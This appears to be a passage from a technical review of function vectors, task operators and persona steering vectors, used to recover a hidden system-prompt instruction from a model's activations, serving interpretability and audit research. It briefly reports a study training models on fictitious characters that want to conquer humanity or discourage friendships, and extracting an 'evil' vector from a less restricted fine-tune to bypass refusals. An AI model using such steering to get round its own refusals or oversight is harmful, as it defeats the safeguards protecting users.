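In the last row, the demonstrations alone gave just under 80%, so the extracted vectors made the model worse and the trained vector made it better.

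Yang and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model favour immediate rewards, using questions that offer a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. ChatGPT-5 rated the resulting answers as more short-sighted than those from either type of extracted vector or from demonstrations.

A trained vector's higher accuracy doesn't make it better evidence of a hidden instruction than a function vector, which comes from what the model computed while following the rule. The trained vector shows only that adding it to the activations produces the right answers, possibly through a different computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, far more than the 240 antonym examples, so it could easily fit incidental features of the data.

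One such feature is the set of answer words. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then applied it to their other six tasks. It reached 46.2% on a similar task with the same two answers, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the rest. They conclude that the direction of a trained vector depends strongly on the words it is trained to make more probable.

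This is a concern for the travel assistant, because a vector trained on its replies might only make the word "train" more likely. The vector could then match the 60% rate on balanced queries without representing a preference between two similar options. An observer could check this with queries that label the options A and B, so that the assistant can recommend the train without using the word.

### Choosing heads, layer, position and prompts

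Causal selection is the better-tested way to choose heads, and the observer needs to do it only once per model. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) selects heads on a simple task in which the answer appears in the prompt, then reuses them to study emotions. The results on Gemma give some support for reusing heads, since the same head ranked first on all six tasks and several others recurred. Todd and colleagues kept about 2–3% of each model's heads, from 10 in GPT-J to 100 in Llama 2 70B.

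Reusing selected heads is particularly helpful for weak rules. A slight preference for trains changes the probability of a recommendation so little that the heads' causal scores would be mostly noise. The observer could instead select heads using demonstrations in which the assistant always recommends the train, then average the outputs of those heads over prompts with the real instruction. This assumes that the same heads carry both the strong and the weak version of the rule, which the observer would have to test.

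One third of the model's depth is a reasonable first guess for the layer. Function vectors have almost no effect in late layers, and in Llama 2 70B the effect drops sharply after layer 48 of 80. It's better to try several layers on labelled examples, then measure the chosen layer's accuracy on different examples. According to *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), function vector and task vector methods usually use 32 labelled examples for such choices. With 32 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences between layers are weak evidence that one layer is better.

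The observer can also avoid choosing a single layer by adding each head's average at the layer it came from. In GPT-J, this worked about as well on most tasks as adding the summed averages at one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised mean accuracy from 44% to 57% across the tasks and methods that Adler and colleagues compared.

Extracted vectors depend heavily on token position, as their failure at the fourth token shows. The observer should record activations where the model is about to give its answer and add the vector at the equivalent token of the new query. If the new prompt also contains demonstrations, more than one token may be suitable. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) replaced the state at every arrow in the prompt, each with its own task vector, and consistently got higher accuracy than replacing only the last one. Yang and colleagues' extracted vectors did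 worse at the last five tokens than at the last one, so the benefit probably comes from using the positions that separate inputs from answers, not just from using more positions.

The remaining choice is which prompts to include. Todd and colleagues excluded prompts that the model answered wrongly, because the model may not have inferred the rule from them and including them would then dilute the average. This filter works when each input has one right answer, but a balanced travel query has no right answer between the train and the coach.

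The observer should first count recommendations to confirm that the instruction changes the model's behaviour on these queries, then keep all the replies, both with the instruction and in the baseline. Keeping only the replies that recommend the train would favour routes on which the train is attractive anyway, so the average would include whatever those routes have in common. Filtering the baseline the same way wouldn't help much, because every remaining reply in both sets would recommend the train, and the difference between the two averages could lose much of the rule's effect.

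## What a function vector contains and how prompts form it

A function vector is a state that makes a model perform a task in prompts similar to the ones the vector came from. This description is more accurate than saying that the vector represents an instruction. A vector that makes a model give antonyms doesn't necessarily represent the instruction to give antonyms. If it did, a written instruction and a list of examples would lead to much the same vector, and so would an open question and a multiple-choice one. In experiments, they mostly don't.

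### Vectors from written instructions

The travel assistant's rule is a written instruction rather than a set of demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from written instructions. They gave Llama 3.1 405B demonstrations of each task and had it write about 200 instructions, such as "Create an opposing term" for antonyms. They kept the five that worked best and averaged the heads' outputs over 100 prompts, each containing one of these instructions and a new input.

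An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for the causal test Davidson and colleagues replaced it with one of three kinds of text, each about as long and as probable under the model as the original:

- random tokens, which form gibberish
- a fragment of Wikipedia, such as "Based in Toledo"
- an instruction for another task, such as "Change to past state"

An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task to do, so this comparison should favour heads that distinguish one task from another. But the choice of comparison made little difference to which heads scored highest, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores. An observer studying the line about trains could likewise replace it with a different preference, such as one for morning departures.

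When the prompt contained only a new input, adding the vector raised the best models' accuracy on 50 simple tasks from below 20% to above 50%. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 8% without an instruction and 85% with one, so the vector has a good part of the instruction's effect but not all of it. The vectors worked much better in models trained to follow instructions than in base models.

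The models used mostly different heads for instructions and demonstrations. The two sets of top 20 heads had 7 in common in the two Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in common in the two Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random selections would have less than one head in common on average, so the overlap is real but small. The top heads for demonstrations had causal scores two to five times as high on average, which suggests the effect of an instruction is spread over more heads.

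Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Because two vectors also make a larger intervention than one, Davidson and colleagues ran a control in which they added the same vector twice. In some models, this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors. The control did less well when they used the best layer for each model, so the two vectors probably carry somewhat different information.

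Davidson and colleagues also combined heads selected on one kind of prompt with average activations from the other. Accuracy always fell, but usually by less when the heads came from instructions and the activations from demonstrations. They conclude that the heads used for instructions play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and that the heads used for demonstrations play a smaller part in following instructions.

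The causal scores support this asymmetry less than they first appear to. In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction heads scored 0.0029 on demonstrations, while the demonstration heads scored only 0.0018 on instructions. But the instruction heads' score was 21% of what the demonstration heads scored on demonstrations, while the demonstration heads' score was 50% of what the instruction heads scored on instructions. Comparing the scores this way reverses their order in all four models, so the case for the asymmetry rests on the accuracy results.

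For the travel assistant, the observer should therefore select heads using written instructions such as "always recommend the train". If the hidden text consists of past conversations, demonstrations are the better choice. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a shared representation that their method fails to find.

### How a model infers the task from demonstrations

One influential theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, attribute it to Xie and colleagues. In this account, the parts of a training document hang together because they share an underlying concept, so a model that predicts text well has to infer that concept. It does the same with demonstrations. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and $t$ ranges over possible tasks, the probability of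 an answer $y$ to a new input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\,p(t \mid D), \qquad p(t \mid D) \propto p(t)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, t)$$

An observer comparing candidate instructions makes the same calculation. For example, "cut → cut" fits both copying a word and putting it into the past tense, so it leaves the odds between the two unchanged. "Go → went" rules out copying. If a prompt contains only "cut → cut", the model should give weight to both tasks, and a vector from that prompt would not correspond to any single instruction.

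In the experiments of *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, the researchers let the final token attend to only one demonstration and the new input, and extracted a vector $v_i$ for that demonstration. They then approximated the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on a demonstration's position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual function vector. Adding the weighted sum to a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the actual vector's accuracy.

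An attention head always outputs a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so some of this additivity follows from the model's design. The results on attention are more informative. On ordinary tasks, the heads mostly favoured recent demonstrations. The researchers then mixed ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations in the same prompt. In one test on past tenses, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. They received 32% of the attention when the model processed each demonstration in isolation, and 61% when later demonstrations could draw on earlier ones.

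Context from other demonstrations could improve the vector either by redirecting the heads' attention or by changing the information the heads copy. When the researchers transferred each effect separately, redirecting attention helped more consistently, while changing the copied information sometimes made the vector worse.

This fits the Bayesian account in outline, since informative demonstrations count for more. It is harder to tell from the vector how strong the evidence is. Under the formula above, each further demonstration like "go → went" adds to the log odds. But a head's attention weights sum to one, so ten similar demonstrations don't make its output ten times as long. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that task vectors tended to get shorter with more demonstrations in Gemma 3 models, but got longer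 in some Qwen3 models. An observer therefore can't use a vector's length to judge how certain the model is of its task.

### Recognising a task and learning it

Demonstrations convey both what kind of answer to give and which answer goes with which input. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) calls the first task recognition and the second task learning, following Pan and colleagues. The distinction comes from experiments in which models still achieved some accuracy when the demonstrations had scrambled labels and so showed only the possible answers.

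Two scores identify the heads responsible, using the fixed vectors that turn the model's final state into logits. A head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto the space spanned by the vectors for the possible answers. Its learning score is how much the output favours the right answer over the others, divided by the recognition score.

Suppose the first coordinate of a head's output promotes "train" and the second promotes "coach". An output of (3, 3, 4) has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of zero, because it promotes both words equally. If "train" is the right answer, an output of (1, 0.2, 0) has a recognition score of 1.0 and a learning score of 0.78. Shrinking that output to a hundredth of its length would leave its learning score unchanged, so a high learning score doesn't show that a head has much influence.

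Yang and colleagues also looked at induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came after them. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. They argue that vectors built from head outputs work largely because they restore recognition, which a prompt without demonstrations lacks.

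The line about trains changes only how often the assistant recommends a train rather than a coach. It involves almost no recognition, because the assistant would recommend one or the other anyway. A vector made mostly of recognition would make a model talk about trains and coaches without favouring either, which is another reason to subtract a baseline of ordinary travel replies.

### A vector as one combined demonstration

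*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a task vector acts like a single demonstration formed by combining the original ones. The argument starts from a simplified model with linear attention, in which inputs and outputs are vectors. With weights $\beta_i$, the combined demonstration has the input $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and the output $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. From this one pair, the simplified model can infer only the mapping

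$$W = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}, \qquad Wx = (\bar{x}\cdot x)\,\bar{y}$$

Because every prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$, the simplified model can turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$ only if the two vectors are identical or exact opposites. Both must be multiples of $\bar{y}$, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Then $y = Wx = cWy = cx = c^2y$, which means $c$ must be 1 or −1.

The researchers tested this prediction on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. Task vectors turned lower-case letters into capitals 91% of the time and capitals into lower case 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when the task was to switch each letter to the other case, compared with 100% when the model saw the demonstrations. For switching verbs between present and past, accuracy was 33% with task vectors and 52% with demonstrations. As predicted, the exceptions were copying, at 98%, and antonyms, at 73%. Antonyms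 were expected to be an exception because they plausibly have roughly opposite vectors.

However, the theory can't be literally true of real language models. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, a task vector couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals. The model must rely heavily on its own knowledge of the alphabet. In a less literal and more plausible version, the vector conveys "change the case" or "make it a capital" but not a direction that depends on the input.

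The comparison with a single demonstration also understates what the vector does. On grammatical tasks, Llama 13B scored 56.2% with one real demonstration, 84.0% with three, and 85.2% with a task vector and no demonstrations. A combination of ten examples may be more informative than any one of them. The researchers present their idea as a conjecture and say it may not fully describe in-context learning.

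These results suggest that a single vector might not encode a conditional rule. For example, a hidden instruction to recommend the train to business travellers and the coach to students also requires opposite answers for different inputs.

### The same task in another format

The format of the question affects the function vector more than the task does. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, using open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly perpendicular.

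The vectors may still have something in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part that makes up 90% of its squared length and a task part that makes up the other 10%, and that all the different parts are perpendicular to each other. The vectors for two different tasks in the same format would then have a cosine of 0.9, and the vectors for the same task in two formats would have a cosine of 0.1. Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors without subtracting a baseline, so subtracting the average for each format might reveal more agreement.

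They looked for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts and checked how well these cosines predicted whether the two prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In the four models, the top 20 heads by this measure and the 20 causally selected heads had between zero and four in common.

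Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French. Given the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B had a 49% probability of starting a French translation and a 2% probability of answering "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose the most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
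|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | the starts of two French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer, even when there were no choices. The concept vectors produced the same answer whatever their source, so they look more like a representation of "antonym". But their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors, and they had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt, whereas a function vector can start one.

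So neither kind of vector has all the properties of an instruction. A function vector is the better choice for an observer who wants to reproduce the behaviour in one format. To find out what a hidden rule is about, it's worth collecting replies in several formats, such as prose, tables and multiple choice, and looking for what the resulting vectors share.

### Where in the prompt the task becomes active

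A task vector is much more local than a written instruction in the prompt, which the model can use at every later token. Li and colleagues took activations from different tokens in prompts for 14 simple tasks and put them into the matching positions of prompts without demonstrations. Activations from the colon just before the answer usually made Gemma 3 perform the task, while those from other fixed parts of the prompt, such as the letter "Q" or the line break before "A", had almost no effect on most tasks.

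Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the prompt's task from nearly all of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary made this easier, but the classifier remained accurate on tasks that used the same words. Information about the task is therefore present long before the model reaches a state that makes it perform the task, so a verbaliser might correctly name a task from an activation that wouldn't make the model perform it.

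Even a task vector taken from the colon doesn't always capture the whole task. On two tasks, counting the fruits in a list and counting the colours, vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half the accuracy that the models had with those demonstrations. When a prompt called for several different subtasks in a row, the vector from the colon supported only the first. Representations of the later subtasks formed at the commas before their answers. A single vector worked better when the model had to repeat the same task or process a whole list.

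These experiments changed one layer at a time, and mostly one token, so they could miss a representation spread over several layers or tokens. They are still another reason to record activations just before the travel assistant names the train or the coach, because in a long reply the preference may not be active during the greeting.

### Tasks that need several vectors

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with one-word answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on a more varied set of 3,096 tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or sorting items into categories. Another language model marked the answers from 0 to 10. Task vectors worked well on some tasks, including translating a text into French and turning a sentence into a command, but the average mark for correctness stayed below 3 at every layer.

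Task vectors failed, for example, at labelling the parts of speech in a sentence. The model labelled each word when given demonstrations, though not always correctly, but repeated the sentence when given the task vector. The vectors consistently scored higher for format than for correctness, so they often conveyed what an answer should look like but not enough information to get it right.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks use a separate vector for each part. To test this, they had the model turn descriptions of cars into structured records of colour, city and model. They took activations from the output of one demonstration and used each at the corresponding place in the new output. Over 100 descriptions, the average probability of the right colour was 2% without a vector, 2% with a single task vector and 61% with the separate vectors. For the city, the figures were 54%,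 55% and 93%.

This is good evidence that one vector at the start of the answer isn't sufficient, but weaker evidence that each of the separate vectors represents a subtask. The vectors came from matching places in records whose fields have a fixed order, so they could instead encode a position in a template, such as "the colour comes next". Either way, an observer who extracts one vector from a complex hidden prompt may recover only the part of the task that was active at that token.

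### Task operators

Xiong and colleagues propose replacing the single vector with a task operator, which changes every attention head in every layer. It follows from the way attention works. Let $u$ be a head's output at some token when the demonstrations are present, and let $u'$ be what the output would be if the head ignored them. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $w$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head copies from the demonstrations, weighted by attention. If 40% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.6. With $u' = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 0.8)$, the output is (0.6, 0.8). A function vector adds only something like $b$, without scaling down the head's existing output.

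The equation is exact for each input, but $w$ and $b$ vary from one input to the next. The operator uses averages over 32 inputs, so in use it is an approximation. Xiong and colleagues also apply it at more positions than earlier methods, including the words of the new input and every token of the answer. These are their results for Qwen3 8B, with eight demonstrations for every method:

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | With demonstrations |
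|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |

Eight worked examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so on the last two tasks the operator probably conveys how to set out a solution. The operator also doesn't help on tasks where demonstrations don't. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.6% on MATH500 without demonstrations, 28.8% with them and 25.4% with the operator. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that the operator reproduces the effect of the demonstrations rather than improving the model in general.

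Much of the advantage comes from covering more positions. On Qwen3 4B, the full operator reversed sequences correctly 39.1% of the time, but only 7.8% when restricted to the fixed parts of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues also tested the scaling and the added vectors separately at those positions, and either one alone scored zero on all five word and sequence tasks. They conclude that an added vector is insufficient, but ordinary function vectors scored 94.5% in the same model on one of those tasks, converting text to capitals. The test shows that this operator needs both parts, but it is little evidence about methods designed to add a single vector.

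The equation holds for any stretch of text in the prompt. An observer who can record the travel assistant's run could therefore apply it to the line about trains alone, although Xiong and colleagues tried it only on demonstrations. The resulting operator would capture the line's direct effect on every head. In Llama 3.1 8B, an operator has 131,072 numbers in its added vectors and 1,024 scaling factors for each token position, compared with 4,096 numbers in a function vector. It would record what the instruction does more fully than a function vector, but would be even harder to put into words.

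## Averaging activations over free-form responses

An instruction to sound playful, favour trains or keep answers short affects a whole response, so its effect may not be concentrated at the token just before the answer, where researchers record function vectors. For such instructions, they usually compute a difference-in-means vector by averaging activations over many free-form responses given with the instruction and subtracting the average over responses given without it. The result depends heavily on which tokens and responses go into each average.

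### The procedure

For a known behaviour, the full procedure is:

1. The observer writes queries that give the behaviour a chance to appear, and several wordings of the instruction. The baseline uses the same queries with no instruction or with an instruction to do something else.
2. The model answers each query several times under each wording.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the responses. The observer discards instructed responses that don't show the behaviour and baseline responses that do.
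4. For each remaining response $r$, the observer averages the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over the response's $T_r$ tokens, leaving out the system prompt and the query.
5. The observer averages the results over the instructed group $R^+$ and the baseline group $R^-$, then subtracts.

$$\bar{h}_\ell(r) = \frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r} h_\ell(r,t), \qquad v_\ell = \frac{1}{|R^+|}\sum_{r \in R^+}\bar{h}_\ell(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R^-|}\sum_{r \in R^-}\bar{h}_\ell(r)$$

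To check the vector, the observer adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the activations while the model answers new queries, trying several layers and values of the strength $\alpha$.

### Steering towards owls and getting acacia trees

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on models that had learned to associate two behaviours. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on documents about each of three fictitious characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone hardly changed how the models answered questions.

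To extract a vector for the love of owls, Hahm and colleagues used 20 questions and ten system prompts. Five prompts asked for a love of owls, and five asked for a contrasting behaviour, such as a love of eagles. They sampled five responses to each question under each prompt, which gave 500 candidate responses per group, each up to 256 tokens long. A judge removed those that didn't follow their prompt. The researchers then tested steering with every combination of layer (32 in all) and strength on ten new questions.

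The vectors brought out the behaviour they came from in 100% of responses at the best settings. They also brought out the other behaviour in the documents:

| Vector extracted for | Other behaviour | Highest rate of the other behaviour | Highest rate after removing its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving owls | Loving acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
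| Rubber-duck explanations | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

In a model that had not seen the documents, the other behaviour never appeared at any layer or strength, so the effect is real. Its size is less certain, because these are the best results of a large sweep with only ten responses per setting. If the true rate were 50% everywhere, the best of 100 independent settings would reach 90% or more about two thirds of the time. System prompts that asked only for the behaviour in the first column also produced the other behaviour in 45% to 56% of responses. Those figures are more reliable because each comes from 300 responses.

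The last column tests whether the two vectors simply overlap. If $v$ is the owl vector and $u$ is a vector extracted in the same way for acacia trees, the researchers steered with

$$\tilde{v} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

For example, with $v = (3, 4)$ and $u = (0, 2)$, this leaves (3, 0), which is perpendicular to $u$. The acacia trees still appeared, so overlap can't fully explain them. The test removes the acacia direction only from the added vector, and it seems most likely that later layers still compute that direction from the owl direction. An observer could test this by also removing the acacia direction from the residual stream at every layer and token.

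This can mislead someone trying to recover instructions. If they extract a vector from a hidden prompt about owls, steer with it and find that the model praises acacia trees, they might conclude that the prompt mentions trees when it may not.

### Persona vectors

Hahm and colleagues took their procedure from persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues describe the original design in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, a scoring guide for the judge and 40 questions, half for extraction and half for evaluation. The model under study gives ten responses to each combination of prompt and extraction question, or 1,000 for each of the two opposing sets of prompts. The procedure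 then filters these responses by the judge's scores.

The method can fail when a model already shows a trait by default. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, already scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering. The strongest steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. An instruction to do what the model already does would likewise leave little for the method to find.

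For the trait "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to give evil responses, so there were no positive responses to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a less restricted fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original. At the best setting, the original model's responses scored an average of 61.6 for evil, although individual scores varied widely.

### Vectors for format, length and words

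Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used activations from prompts instead of responses. They gave four models each query with and without an instruction, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences. At that token the model has processed the instruction but has not yet generated any text.

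For format instructions, such as writing in lower case, they built about 450 synthetic examples per instruction for extraction and validation. They scaled each vector to length 1 and chose the steering strength separately for each input:

$$\alpha = \bar{z} - h \cdot v$$

Here $h \cdot v$ measures how far the current activation points along the vector, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of this value on prompts with the instruction. If the average is 8 and the current value is 5, the strength is 3. When the prompt had no written instruction, steering raised the share of responses that met the requirement from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt had one, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably helped two of the four models.

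The length vector came from 50 queries with additions such as "Be concise". When asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues later extracted a similar vector from 540 pairs of prompts. That vector generally worked best in the middle layers, whereas vectors for changing the language tended to work better in earlier ones.

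Stolfo and colleagues needed only 20 queries to get a vector that made a model include a chosen word. But vectors from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely, so they had to subtract the vector for including the word instead. A vector from the prompt may therefore reflect what the instruction mentions rather than what it requires. If the travel assistant's hidden line said to avoid trains, such a vector might still make the word "train" more likely.

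Another instruction was to end the response with a particular sentence, which was different in each example. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the vector was bad at producing the right sentence because it was averaged over these examples.

### Which tokens to read

*SYNC* (2026) justifies averaging over all response tokens by arguing that a persona belongs to the response as a whole. Some evidence supports this choice. Chen, Arditi and colleagues compared response averages with activations from prompt tokens and chose the response averages. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over tokens also worked better than using the last one for language vectors, and suggests that the last token is too sensitive to punctuation and position.

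Averaging over the whole response works badly for a behaviour that takes up only a small part of it. Suppose the preference for trains shifts the activations by 1 unit during a ten-token recommendation and has no effect on the other 90 tokens. The average then shifts by only 0.1 units. Averaging over 100 tokens instead of ten also reduces noise, but by a factor of about 3.2 at best, so the signal becomes harder to detect.

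In this case, it is better to average over only the relevant passage. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* does this for behaviours such as backtracking. GPT-4o marked the passages where a model abandoned its approach, and the researchers averaged activations over up to ten tokens for each passage, including the token just before it, where the change of approach is presumably computed.

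Recording activations at the last prompt token avoids mixing in the words of the response, and Braun's vectors converged much faster when he recorded activations before any answer. But a chat prompt ends with several formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, so "the last token" is ambiguous. In tests on 512 concepts, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that the choice among these tokens could greatly affect steering, so the observer should try each of them.

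### Long responses and large differences

The formula above averages within each response first, so every response counts equally. A common shortcut pools all the tokens in a group and takes one mean, which weights each response by its length.

Suppose an activation's first coordinate represents a playful tone and the second represents the use of long lists. Two playful replies of 50 tokens each have an average activation of (1, 0), and one 400-token list has (0, 1). These are the two ways of averaging them:

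| Weighting | Calculation | Mean | Cosine with the playful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response equally | [(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1)] / 3 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.89 |
| Each token equally | [50 × (1, 0) + 50 × (1, 0) + 400 × (0, 1)] / 500 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.24 |

The long list is one of three responses, but token weighting makes it contribute 80% of the mean. The mean is also about as noisy as an equally weighted average of 1.5 responses.

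Equal weighting doesn't remove every effect of length. If the instruction makes replies longer, the instructed average includes more late positions, where activations may differ for reasons unrelated to the instruction. The observer can check for this by averaging activations over only the first 50 tokens of every response and seeing whether the vector changes.

A response can also dominate the average if its activations are unusually different from the baseline. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that averaging raw differences gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference. Scaling every difference to length 1 would prevent this, but it would also amplify the differences between pairs that differ only by noise.

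### What the judge's filter selects

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, consider filtering necessary, particularly early in training, when models often write incoherent text. Their judge scored each response for both the trait and coherence. Kocielnik and colleagues did not filter, and both of their groups included responses that began "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences", which reduces the difference between the groups.

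Filtering can also leave the two groups with different mixes of topics. If the model is playful about holidays but not about tax, discarding the serious replies leaves mostly replies about holidays in the instructed group, while the baseline still covers both topics. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by filtering matched pairs. It keeps a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 for the trait and the negative one scores below 50, so both groups contain the same questions.

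When the hidden line creates only a slight preference, even a paired filter can produce a spurious result. Suppose the observer keeps only instructed replies that recommend the train and baseline replies that recommend the coach. The difference between the groups will be large, but it would be just as large if the hidden line had no effect, because the filter itself separates train replies from coach replies. The observer can check for this by applying the same filter to two sets of baseline replies, keeping train replies from one and coach replies from the other. If this produces much the same vector, the original vector is not evidence about the hidden line.

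*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the gap between the two groups and how well the vector steered, so a longer vector is not evidence that the filter has helped.

### Matching the baseline

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) matches its contrasting sentences for length, topic and sentence structure to keep such differences out of the vector. The answers need balancing too. *TopoSteer* (2026) models each difference as the sum of a context part, a behaviour part and an answer-word part, which is positive when the matching answer is "Yes" and negative when it is "No". The answer-word part cancels in the average only if "Yes" and "No" are the matching answer equally often. If "Yes" is the matching answer in 80% of pairs, 60% of the answer-word part remains (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6).

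Two sets of responses to the same queries can still differ in more than the intended trait. Kocielnik and colleagues extracted a vector for risk-taking with 12 questions written to probe general personality. When asked about a looming deadline, the cautious persona described careful planning and the bold one described spontaneity, so the responses differed in conscientiousness as well as risk-taking. The observer should choose queries where the suspected instruction could affect the response but related traits are unlikely to show.

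The kind of response matters even more. Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine ways of extracting a risk-taking vector on four models, using two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. Vectors from descriptions of risk-takers or personality types clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed gambling choices. Vectors from the models' own choices in a gambling task changed gambling choices in all 16 tests and had little effect on questionnaire answers. Only 7% of these vectors' effect on gambling carried over to the other gambling task.

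For the travel assistant, the responses should therefore be actual recommendations. If the observer averages replies in which the assistant talks about its attitude to trains, the resulting vector may change only what the assistant says about itself.

Vectors from explicit instructions to take risks seemed to affect both gambling and questionnaire answers. But when the researchers removed directions for surface features, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained. An observer could similarly remove the direction for merely mentioning trains from a vector, then check whether what remains still changes the recommendations.

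### When the instruction is unknown

If the observer doesn't know what behaviour to look for, a judge has no criterion for filtering responses and nobody can write an opposite instruction. The average then has to include all the responses, and the baseline has to come from a neutral prompt or another version of the model.

If the prompt is hidden, the observer may be able to record the model's activations but not read or edit the prompt. A neutral system prompt is then the obvious baseline, although the difference in activations will also reflect everything in the hidden prompt besides the instruction being studied. The observer can at least run the same replies through the model under both prompts, so that most of the wording's effect on the activations cancels.

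For a habit acquired in training, the natural comparison is with the model before that training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a fine-tuned model and its original. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

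The differences revealed the subject of the training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers turned the differences into words and sample texts, and an AI agent given these identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models succeeded in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses neutral prompts, so any clue must come from the activations. An observer with only the two models' logits can compare those instead, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does.

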